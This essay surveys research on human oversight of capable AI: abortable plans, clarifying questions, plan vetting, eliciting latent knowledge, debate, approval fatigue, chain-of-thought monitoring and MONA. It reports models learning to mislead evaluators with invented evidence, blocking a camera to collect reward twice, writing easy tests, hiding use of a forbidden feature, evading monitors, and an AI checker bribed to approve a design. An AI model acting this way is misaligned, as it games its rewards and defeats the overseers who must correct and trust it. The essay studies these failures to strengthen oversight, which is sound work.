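If the AI fails to ask, or gets a bad answer, the operators need to be able to stop the task. Yudkowsky, in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI that paints a car with nanomachines that copy themselves. Switching off the AI might leave the machines running. In an abortable plan, the AI builds them so that one command makes every machine, including the copies, quietly destroy itself. The work done so far and the abort must together have very little impact, whenever the command comes. In symbols,

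$$d(\text{first } t \text{ steps, then abort};\ \text{baseline}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

where *d* measures impact and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit. Abortable plans therefore need a good measure of impact, with all the difficulties that involves.

Some steps also can't be undone. If the AI is halfway through removing a tumour, a sensible abort would close the wound instead of just stopping, but the patient would still have had an operation. An abort command also does nothing until someone notices it is needed. A good time to ask is therefore just before the first step an abort couldn't reverse. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly recommends that software agents get explicit approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

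### Do today's agents ask?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models released in late 2025, each on 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions and Claude halfway through, by which point an agent may have done something it can't undo.

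An AI shouldn't ask all its questions at the start, because it may notice some gaps only once it begins working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A language model played a knowledgeable colleague, answering questions about the gaps and calling all other questions irrelevant. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task.

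GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 86% with full information but 5% when it had to ask for what was missing. Claude solved 91% and 39%. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work. In 45% of what the researchers classed as Claude's alignment failures, it recognized that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

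*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of omission in 20,160 runs across five models and four harnesses. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all its rules, including any that the instructions left out.

| Missing from the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
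| Context, such as which data to use | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules about what is allowed | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% |

No one answered the agents' questions in these runs. When an agent asked one, Huang and colleagues replaced the run's result with the same system's average under full instructions, so the last column assumes that one question would have recovered everything missing from the instructions.

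The most worrying result for the argument about wishes is that agents rarely asked about missing rules. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it lacks a goal, but it can usually finish the job without knowing the rules. When the rules were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke at least one rule in about 95%. This test is harsh, since nobody can reliably obey rules they haven't heard. It still shows that agents seldom ask about omissions that don't stop them from finishing, such as the user's failure to tell the Outcome Pump that the mother should survive.

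How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. Across all the incomplete conditions, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents using the other three.

Newer models don't always ask about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

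Cutting needless questions without losing useful ones is hard. In engineering design tasks described in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), letting an agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but also led it to ask 45 questions about instructions that were already complete. Limiting its questions to points it had marked as assumptions eliminated those 45, but left three fewer correct results.

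Success rates can hide an agent's failure to resolve ambiguity. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successes on tasks that called for clarification and found that the agent had left the ambiguity unresolved in 69 of them. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. Most of the rest were lucky guesses. On a test that checks only the result, these would earn the same credit as successes reached by asking a good question.

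Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Its questions and its results both improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

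$$\text{value} = \ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{reply}) - \ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{no reply})$$

A reply that raises this probability from 25% to 75% is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that leaves it unchanged is worth zero. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark which requests are ambiguous. Both methods require someone to know, during training, what is missing or what the right answer is. Neither can directly reward a question about a danger the trainers haven't thought of.

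## Can people vet a plan for consequences they never anticipated?

An operator who can't count on an AI to ask about every danger can still read its plan before letting it act. This avoids a difficulty Yudkowsky raised in the 2007 essay, where he argued that a wish sounds safer than it is because people "don't even consider" the plans they would hate. Unlike a wisher, a reviewer can rule out the exploding gas main without thinking of it first, as long as the plan mentions it.

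Any written plan leaves out nearly everything that will happen, and the person reviewing it has the same blind spots as the person who made the wish. If the Outcome Pump printed its plan and waited for approval, a user who read that the gas main was about to explode would refuse at once. But the plan might say only, "Raise the gas pressure at 3:12. By 3:13 the mother is 100 metres from the building." Both statements are true, and a user who would never think of blowing up the building may not think to ask how she gets there.

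A reviewer who sends bad plans back also gets more chances to make a mistake. A hypothetical reviewer who catches 95% of harmful plans will more likely than not approve at least one of 14 such plans, if the mistakes are independent.

### Four ways to miss the poison

If the order is to paint every car pink and the paint gives off a poisonous vapour, a reviewer could miss the danger for different reasons.

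| Why the reviewer misses it | What the plan contains | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is omitted | The name of the paint, but nothing about the vapour, which the AI has predicted | A truthful answer to "Will this hurt anyone?" |
| It is buried | A note about the vapour on page 41,000 | Someone or something that points to the page |
| It is beyond the reviewer's knowledge | The full formula, from which no chemist could tell that the vapour is poisonous | A forecast in plain terms, such as how many people will fall ill |
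| It is unknown to the AI too | Everything the AI knows | A test, or the harm itself |

Arbital expects operators to ask the AI further questions about its plan. These can uncover a consequence the plan omits, if one of the questions is broad enough and the AI answers truthfully. They can also help when a harm is buried in the plan, because the operators don't have to find the page that mentions it themselves.

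More detail about a plan's method won't help people foresee a harm that is beyond their knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that a very intelligent genie might do something no person would think of, just as a chimpanzee wouldn't think of detonating a nuclear weapon. The chimpanzee wouldn't learn from the weapon's blueprints what it would do. But it might well object to a picture of its forest on fire, and people could likewise judge a forecast of a plan's results without understanding what produces them.

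Sometimes nobody knows that a plan will cause harm. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they were much less poisonous than the alternatives. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An honest AI with the knowledge of 1930 would have told a reviewer that the gases were safe.

### Is it easier to check a plan than to devise one?

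Vetting a plan is useful mainly if checking it takes less skill than devising it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano wrote that checking is "much, much easier" than devising in virtually every field of research and development.

Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. The six-digit code to a combination lock may take a million tries to find, but only one to check. The class of problems called NP consists of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. Examples from different fields give conflicting evidence on whether plans are also easier to check than to devise.

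Checking works best on mathematical proofs. A simple program can check every step of a machine-readable proof, so the prover's honesty doesn't matter. In a September 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would become the obvious line of research to pursue. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem, because he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world by itself. Proofs written for people are less reliable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained a mistake that nobody found for eleven years.

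Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see whether a move is legal or gives checkmate, but to judge whether it is good, a player has to consider the replies. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for both sides means considering 30⁶, or about 729 million, sequences. A weak player can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder, although a stronger player could show them the reply that refutes the blunder, and they would probably understand.

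Researchers can test a drug without knowing how it works, but a trial covers only the effects that someone measures, in the patients who take part, for as long as it runs. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 patients who take it in a trial will die from it. A trial also exposes people to the drug, so it can't check the drug's effects before anyone acts.

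A large software change is harder to check than it looks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes a customer who receives a lot of code from a contractor and wants to know whether it does what he wanted and has no security holes. A program could check the code against an exact specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code. A reader added that programmers can keep to methods they understand in their own code, but reviewers have to deal with whatever the programmer did. Another replied that a good reviewer sends back anything that is too hard to follow. The dangerous mistakes are then in code that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about.

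The lock and the proof each have an exact test that covers everything the checker cares about. A plan has no such test, because the checker wants to know that none of its consequences are unacceptable, and nobody can list them all. People can easily recognize a flaw once someone points it out, but they have much more trouble establishing that a plan has none.

Wentworth thinks this kind of difficulty is everywhere. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed. Customers don't know what to look for, so companies have little reason to fix such faults. One reader had the opposite experience and mostly discovered clever ideas in popular products that he hadn't appreciated. Someone else found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers,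 since the disagreement is itself some evidence that they often don't.

### Is any plan both checkable and powerful enough?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that "no pivotal output of an AGI" is both humanly checkable and able to save the world. He argued that because people can't already perform a pivotal act, the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. So they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else those actions will do. He thinks people could fully understand a plan's effects in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field.

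Yudkowsky compares a plan's reviewers to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know. A modern equivalent might be the instructions for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. In a November 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky described megabytes of such instructions, which no human could check.

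As a general argument, this has a gap. People who can't find something may still be able to check it once they have it, as the lock shows. They also don't need to know all of a plan's effects, only to rule out the terrible ones. And people in the thirteenth century could have built one air conditioner and felt the air. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on pivotal plans being hard to check, unlike locks, and too dangerous to try on a small scale. That is plausible for self-copying machines released into the open air, but much less so for a research paper.

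Christiano called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He gave a contribution to alignment research as an example of something people could check. He also doubted that the first AIs to transform the world would understand much that people don't. AIs might transform the world before they reach that stage, by being fast and cheap, and much of their science might proceed through steps that human scientists would recognize. If so, reviewers would struggle mainly with the amount of material, and other AIs could help with that.

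Shah argued that if an AI only states plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads. He thought restricting an AI this way wouldn't solve the problem but would raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. He saw a real chance that the level would rise far enough to allow a pivotal act before AI reached it. Yudkowsky thought this gained very little, because a plan powerful enough to save the world is just as dangerous when people carry it out.

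Yudkowsky also accused optimists of switching examples in the middle of the argument. When asked how powerful their AI is, they imagine it supplying recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. The challenge is fair, and anyone who relies on vetting should name a single plan that is both powerful enough and checkable. Christiano proposes alignment research, and the dispute is largely about whether people can tell good alignment research from bad.

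Many ambitious plans also can't be written down in full. If an AI proposes to run experiments and then build whatever the results suggest, nobody can read the later steps because they don't exist yet. People who approve such a plan have to trust how the AI will choose those steps, unless it stops for review at each stage.

Christiano doesn't think people could check everything. In the same reply to Yudkowsky, he listed difficulties he considered at least as important, including an AI that tampers with sensors in a way people wouldn't recognize even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. He had written about that problem the year before.

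### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for people to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI considers many sequences of actions, and a part called the predictor works out what the camera would show after each one. People can't follow the actions, but they can watch the predicted video and say whether the diamond seems safe. A second program learns to imitate their verdicts, and the AI uses it to choose and carry out a plan whose video people would probably judge safe.

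This method vets a plan by its results, the remedy suggested earlier for plans beyond the reviewer's knowledge. It fails if the AI finds a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Yet the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since it correctly predicts the false picture the camera will show. Christiano and his co-authors, who wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), call such information latent knowledge and want a way to extract it from the predictor.

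The natural approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers can show it many simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in training. One, the direct translator, translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

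| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief carries it out in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| An undetectable fake replaces it | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and the trainers can't include it because they would give the wrong answer. If they also make mistakes in the simpler cases, training will favour the human simulator, which copies their mistakes. An AI with this reporter has an incentive to choose a plan that fools people, because the reporter will then agree with them.

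ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A person thinks about where the diamond is, while the predictor may track what is at every point in the room. In this simple case, a short calculation turns one into the other. If an AI describes the world in a very unfamiliar way, nobody knows how to find the right calculation or recognize it.

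Christiano and colleagues looked for better training methods by proposing one and then trying to imagine how it could fail. In one proposal, a human operator tampers with the camera and supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses and the operator uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 will pass, and it will still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

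ARC later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses two worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both because the video is the same, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could vary its answers with anything that distinguishes the two worlds, so the reward would still have to favour differences that concern the diamond.

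None of this shows that a real AI would learn to be a human simulator. Christiano and his co-authors thought the simple training method might well work, because translating the information in the predictor may be the most natural way to answer. They still rejected any method if they could describe a way it might fail, however unlikely, because they wanted a method that would keep working as AIs became far more capable than people.

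Even a perfect direct translator answers only the questions people ask, so it may not reveal harms they didn't anticipate. The vault's owners know they care about the diamond, so they ask about it. If the AI protects the diamond by pumping the air out of the vault while a guard is inside, a truthful answer about the diamond won't mention the guard. To learn that he is in danger, someone has to ask about him or ask a question general enough to include him.

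### Can a second AI find what the reviewer would miss?

A second AI could look for the right questions. In the simplest arrangement, one AI proposes a plan and another, the critic, earns a reward for objections that a human judge finds convincing. This makes use of the fact that it is easier to recognize a flaw than to rule out all flaws. The judge wants a plan that meets this condition:

$$\text{acceptable} \iff \text{for every objection, some reply satisfies the judge}$$

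The judge could never go through every objection, but the critic needs only one that has no good reply. The word "guard" might be enough. A critic could also point out a note on page 41,000, or a reply in chess that a weak player would never find.

In a debate, the two AIs keep answering each other, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. This can reduce a very large question to a small one. Suppose the plan for the cars has 1,048,576 steps, and the planner claims that they release at most 3 grams of poison altogether. If the critic disagrees, the planner must say how much each half of the plan releases, and the two figures can't total more than 3 grams. If the claim is false, at least one of these figures is too low. The critic picks that half, the planner divides its figure again, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. If the claim is true, the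 planner can give accurate figures throughout, and the critic's objection will fail.

The critic has to know which part of the plan produces the poison. If all the poison comes from one step and the critic picks halves at random, its chance of reaching that step is about one in a million. The judge has to be able to check the single step that remains, and can't if it involves chemistry that nobody understands. The harm also has to be divisible among the steps, which is true of an amount of poison but probably not of a plan's effect on trust between two countries.

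If a judge makes mistakes, the AIs will learn to exploit them. Critics will learn to raise false objections against every plan if these often succeed, and planners will learn to give smooth but empty replies if those succeed. Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to be so good at manipulating people that debates would be useless. Christiano thought an AI could easily be capable of such an act without being that good at manipulation, since developers would train AIs mainly for research and give them tools for it. Experiments are needed to find out how well people judge such arguments.

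The two AIs might also cooperate. In an example from *AGI Ruin*, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanosystem, and one that secretly wants paperclips checks it. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. Christiano replied that training can select AIs that raise compelling objections, so the method needn't depend on what they want or on their distrust of each other. He also thought early AIs would be too messy to verify each other's commitments by reading code. His reply is strongest while trainers can still recognize a good objection, because after that they can't tell whether a critic found no problems or hid the ones it found.

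Even if debate worked as intended, Christiano and his co-authors didn't think it would solve the problem of the diamond. AIs might be able to teach people new science until they could follow the predictor's reasoning, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor did. They compare a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the explanations need much more computation, developers may settle for the predictions, and the judge will have nothing to check them against.

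A critic might also know about dangers that the planner doesn't, if the two had different training. But two AIs with the knowledge of 1930 could have debated refrigerants at any length without either mentioning the ozone layer. A trial in a few thousand kitchens wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it would have released far too little gas.

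## How well do people judge AI work that they cannot fully check?

To measure how well people check AI work, an experimenter has to know which parts are wrong. Most of the evidence therefore concerns errors that somebody had already found using more time, more information or a better test than the judge had. A careful enough judge could have spotted these errors too, but experimenters would find it much harder to build an answer key for consequences that nobody has thought of.

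### Does training for approval hide mistakes?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged AI models' answers before and after the models were trained to earn high ratings. One small open model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. For the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

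The models were trained with rewards that approximated human judgment in different ways. One reading model learned from ratings of similar arguments, and another from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
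|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

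The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students had to rely on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

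The judges worked under time limits and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they judged. The errors were also detectable, since readers without a time limit had established the right answers and a full set of tests exposed the bad code. Still, the result supports Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people approve by mistake. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the judges' approval became weaker evidence of quality once the models were trained to get it.

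### Can a critic point out what a reviewer missed?

OpenAI has tested whether a second model can help people check AI work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to describe problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless".

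However, the critics sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. This division of labour suits code because a programmer can usually confirm a reported bug. But a reviewer told that a new paint might poison people may have no way to tell whether the critic invented the danger.

### What do judges gain from a debate?

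In debate experiments, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the experts could read a text that the judges couldn't see.

| Experts | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
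|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI models | 78% | 80% |

Debate clearly helped when the experts were people. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. AI consultants fooled judges less often, partly because the models of 2023 were bad at arguing for wrong answers, but that probably won't last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a later experiment in which judges agreed with AI consultants more often as the consultants became stronger, which made the judges less accurate.

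Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Over five experiments, the researchers collected 507 human decisions.

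Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants answered a related question after the debate instead of the original one, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues' own statistical test doesn't support their claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. A weighted vote among several people was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

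Despite these gains, people still got more than 40% of questions with two possible answers wrong after an ordinary debate. Discussion among judges could also make their judgments worse. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

Developers would like AI judges to do much of this judging, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports somewhat more encouraging results, with some evidence that stronger debaters lead weak AI judges to more accurate verdicts.

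Training on the verdicts raises the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Carro and colleagues mention one experiment in which training with debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They mention another in which debate training reduced reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject.

### How fast does oversight weaken as the gap grows?

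*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI and a stronger one. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every eleven games. Each AI has a rating for general ability and another for each game, because general ability helps more in some games than in others.

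The study also considers a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for checking the next. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the calculated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the bluffing game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

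Oversight would succeed far more often in debate than in the other games, but it would still fail almost half the time. These figures depend on how well the fitted curves describe systems that don't exist yet. The overseers were also AI models rather than people, and every game had a definite winner. A human reviewing an ambitious plan may never find out whether they judged it correctly.

### Do people read what they approve?

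Judges in an experiment at least know that their job is to judge, while users of a coding agent are usually trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve them without reading them.

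Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. But the danger was in plain view, and reviewers are unlikely to do better when a harm is buried on page 41,000 of a plan.

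The checker also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the cases it missed, the checker recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

People seem to take more care over whole plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. This is encouraging for plan vetting, though someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without noticing any danger.

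Clearer descriptions alone don't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's instructions. Each request stated in plain language what the assistant would do. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people may have welcomed. Excluding it, the approval rate is still about 32%.

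Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unauthorized actions the system asked them about. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because people in the second group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask me", and Yan recruited some of them later. Nothing real was at stake for anyone, and some people may have liked the extra help.

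Real requests are often much less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

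People who monitor an automatic system that almost always works, as pilots do, tend to become worse at noticing when it fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. A doctor may accept a computer's wrong reading of a scan that they would have read correctly alone. The same problem in a genie's operators is called the Valley of Dangerous Complacency.

Approval rates may also miss some of the oversight that people provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. Watching an agent this way is useful only if the user can step in before it does something irreversible.

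### More code than anyone can review

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague can inspect before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and it accepted about the same share of pull requests as before.

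On public projects, the amount of code people submit seems to affect human review at least as much as whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open AI research and development projects on GitHub. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For the people who submitted the most, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

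Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both could be true if people review fewer AI-generated changes but spend longer on each one. None of these figures measures how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

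### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model reasons that a paint will poison people but leaves this out of its plan, someone reading the chain of thought could find it. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

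OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include signs of its misbehaviour. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

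OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor, and it has found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. A LessWrong post, *Astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

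By contrast, Anthropic's checker for Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not what the agent says, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous command is safe. It performed worse when Anthropic also let it read the agent's words and the results of the agent's actions. Checking actions and checking reasoning can work together, since either may look dangerous when the other doesn't. But a chain of thought can't reveal a harm that the model hasn't considered.

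### When the overseer cannot detect the harm

In all these experiments and figures, people missed things they might have caught. Far fewer studies examine harms that the overseer cannot detect, and of the experiments described here, only those on a training method called MONA come close. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, each of which may look harmless.

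In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow. If an odd first step leads to a large reward later, training reinforces it, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA cuts this connection. At each step, the agent maximizes only

$$r_t + f_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $f_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing the results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

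In one test, an agent had to push a single block into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera's view so that it could collect the reward twice. Under MONA, the agent gained nothing by obstructing the camera, because that step earned no credit in the forecast. The overseer didn't need to recognize or forbid the trick.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

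In the third test, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to grant the loan, but the researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. The ordinary agent learned to use nationality without alerting a monitor. The agent trained with MONA scored lower, about as well as possible without using nationality.

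In these tests, most of the reward lost by using MONA had come from cheating, but the method can also reduce real performance. An agent won't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

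Letting the agent look a few steps ahead recovers some performance but makes reward hacking more likely. Reward hacking also returned when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based the forecast on the score of its decision. MONA also doesn't help when a single action looks good but isn't, so its designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

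No human judges took part in these tests, and the researchers had built the loopholes themselves, so they knew about the harms that were hidden from the overseer. MONA also can't correct an overseer's honest mistake in a forecast. For example, an overseer in 1930 would have predicted good results from filling a refrigerator with chlorofluorocarbons.

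## Do today's AI agents keep to the task they were given?

People already give AI agents many orders of the kind Arbital wanted to give a genie. They ask in ordinary words for a limited job, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, and the agent chooses how to do it. We can therefore partly test whether a capable system can do a small job and nothing else by measuring how often agents overstep.

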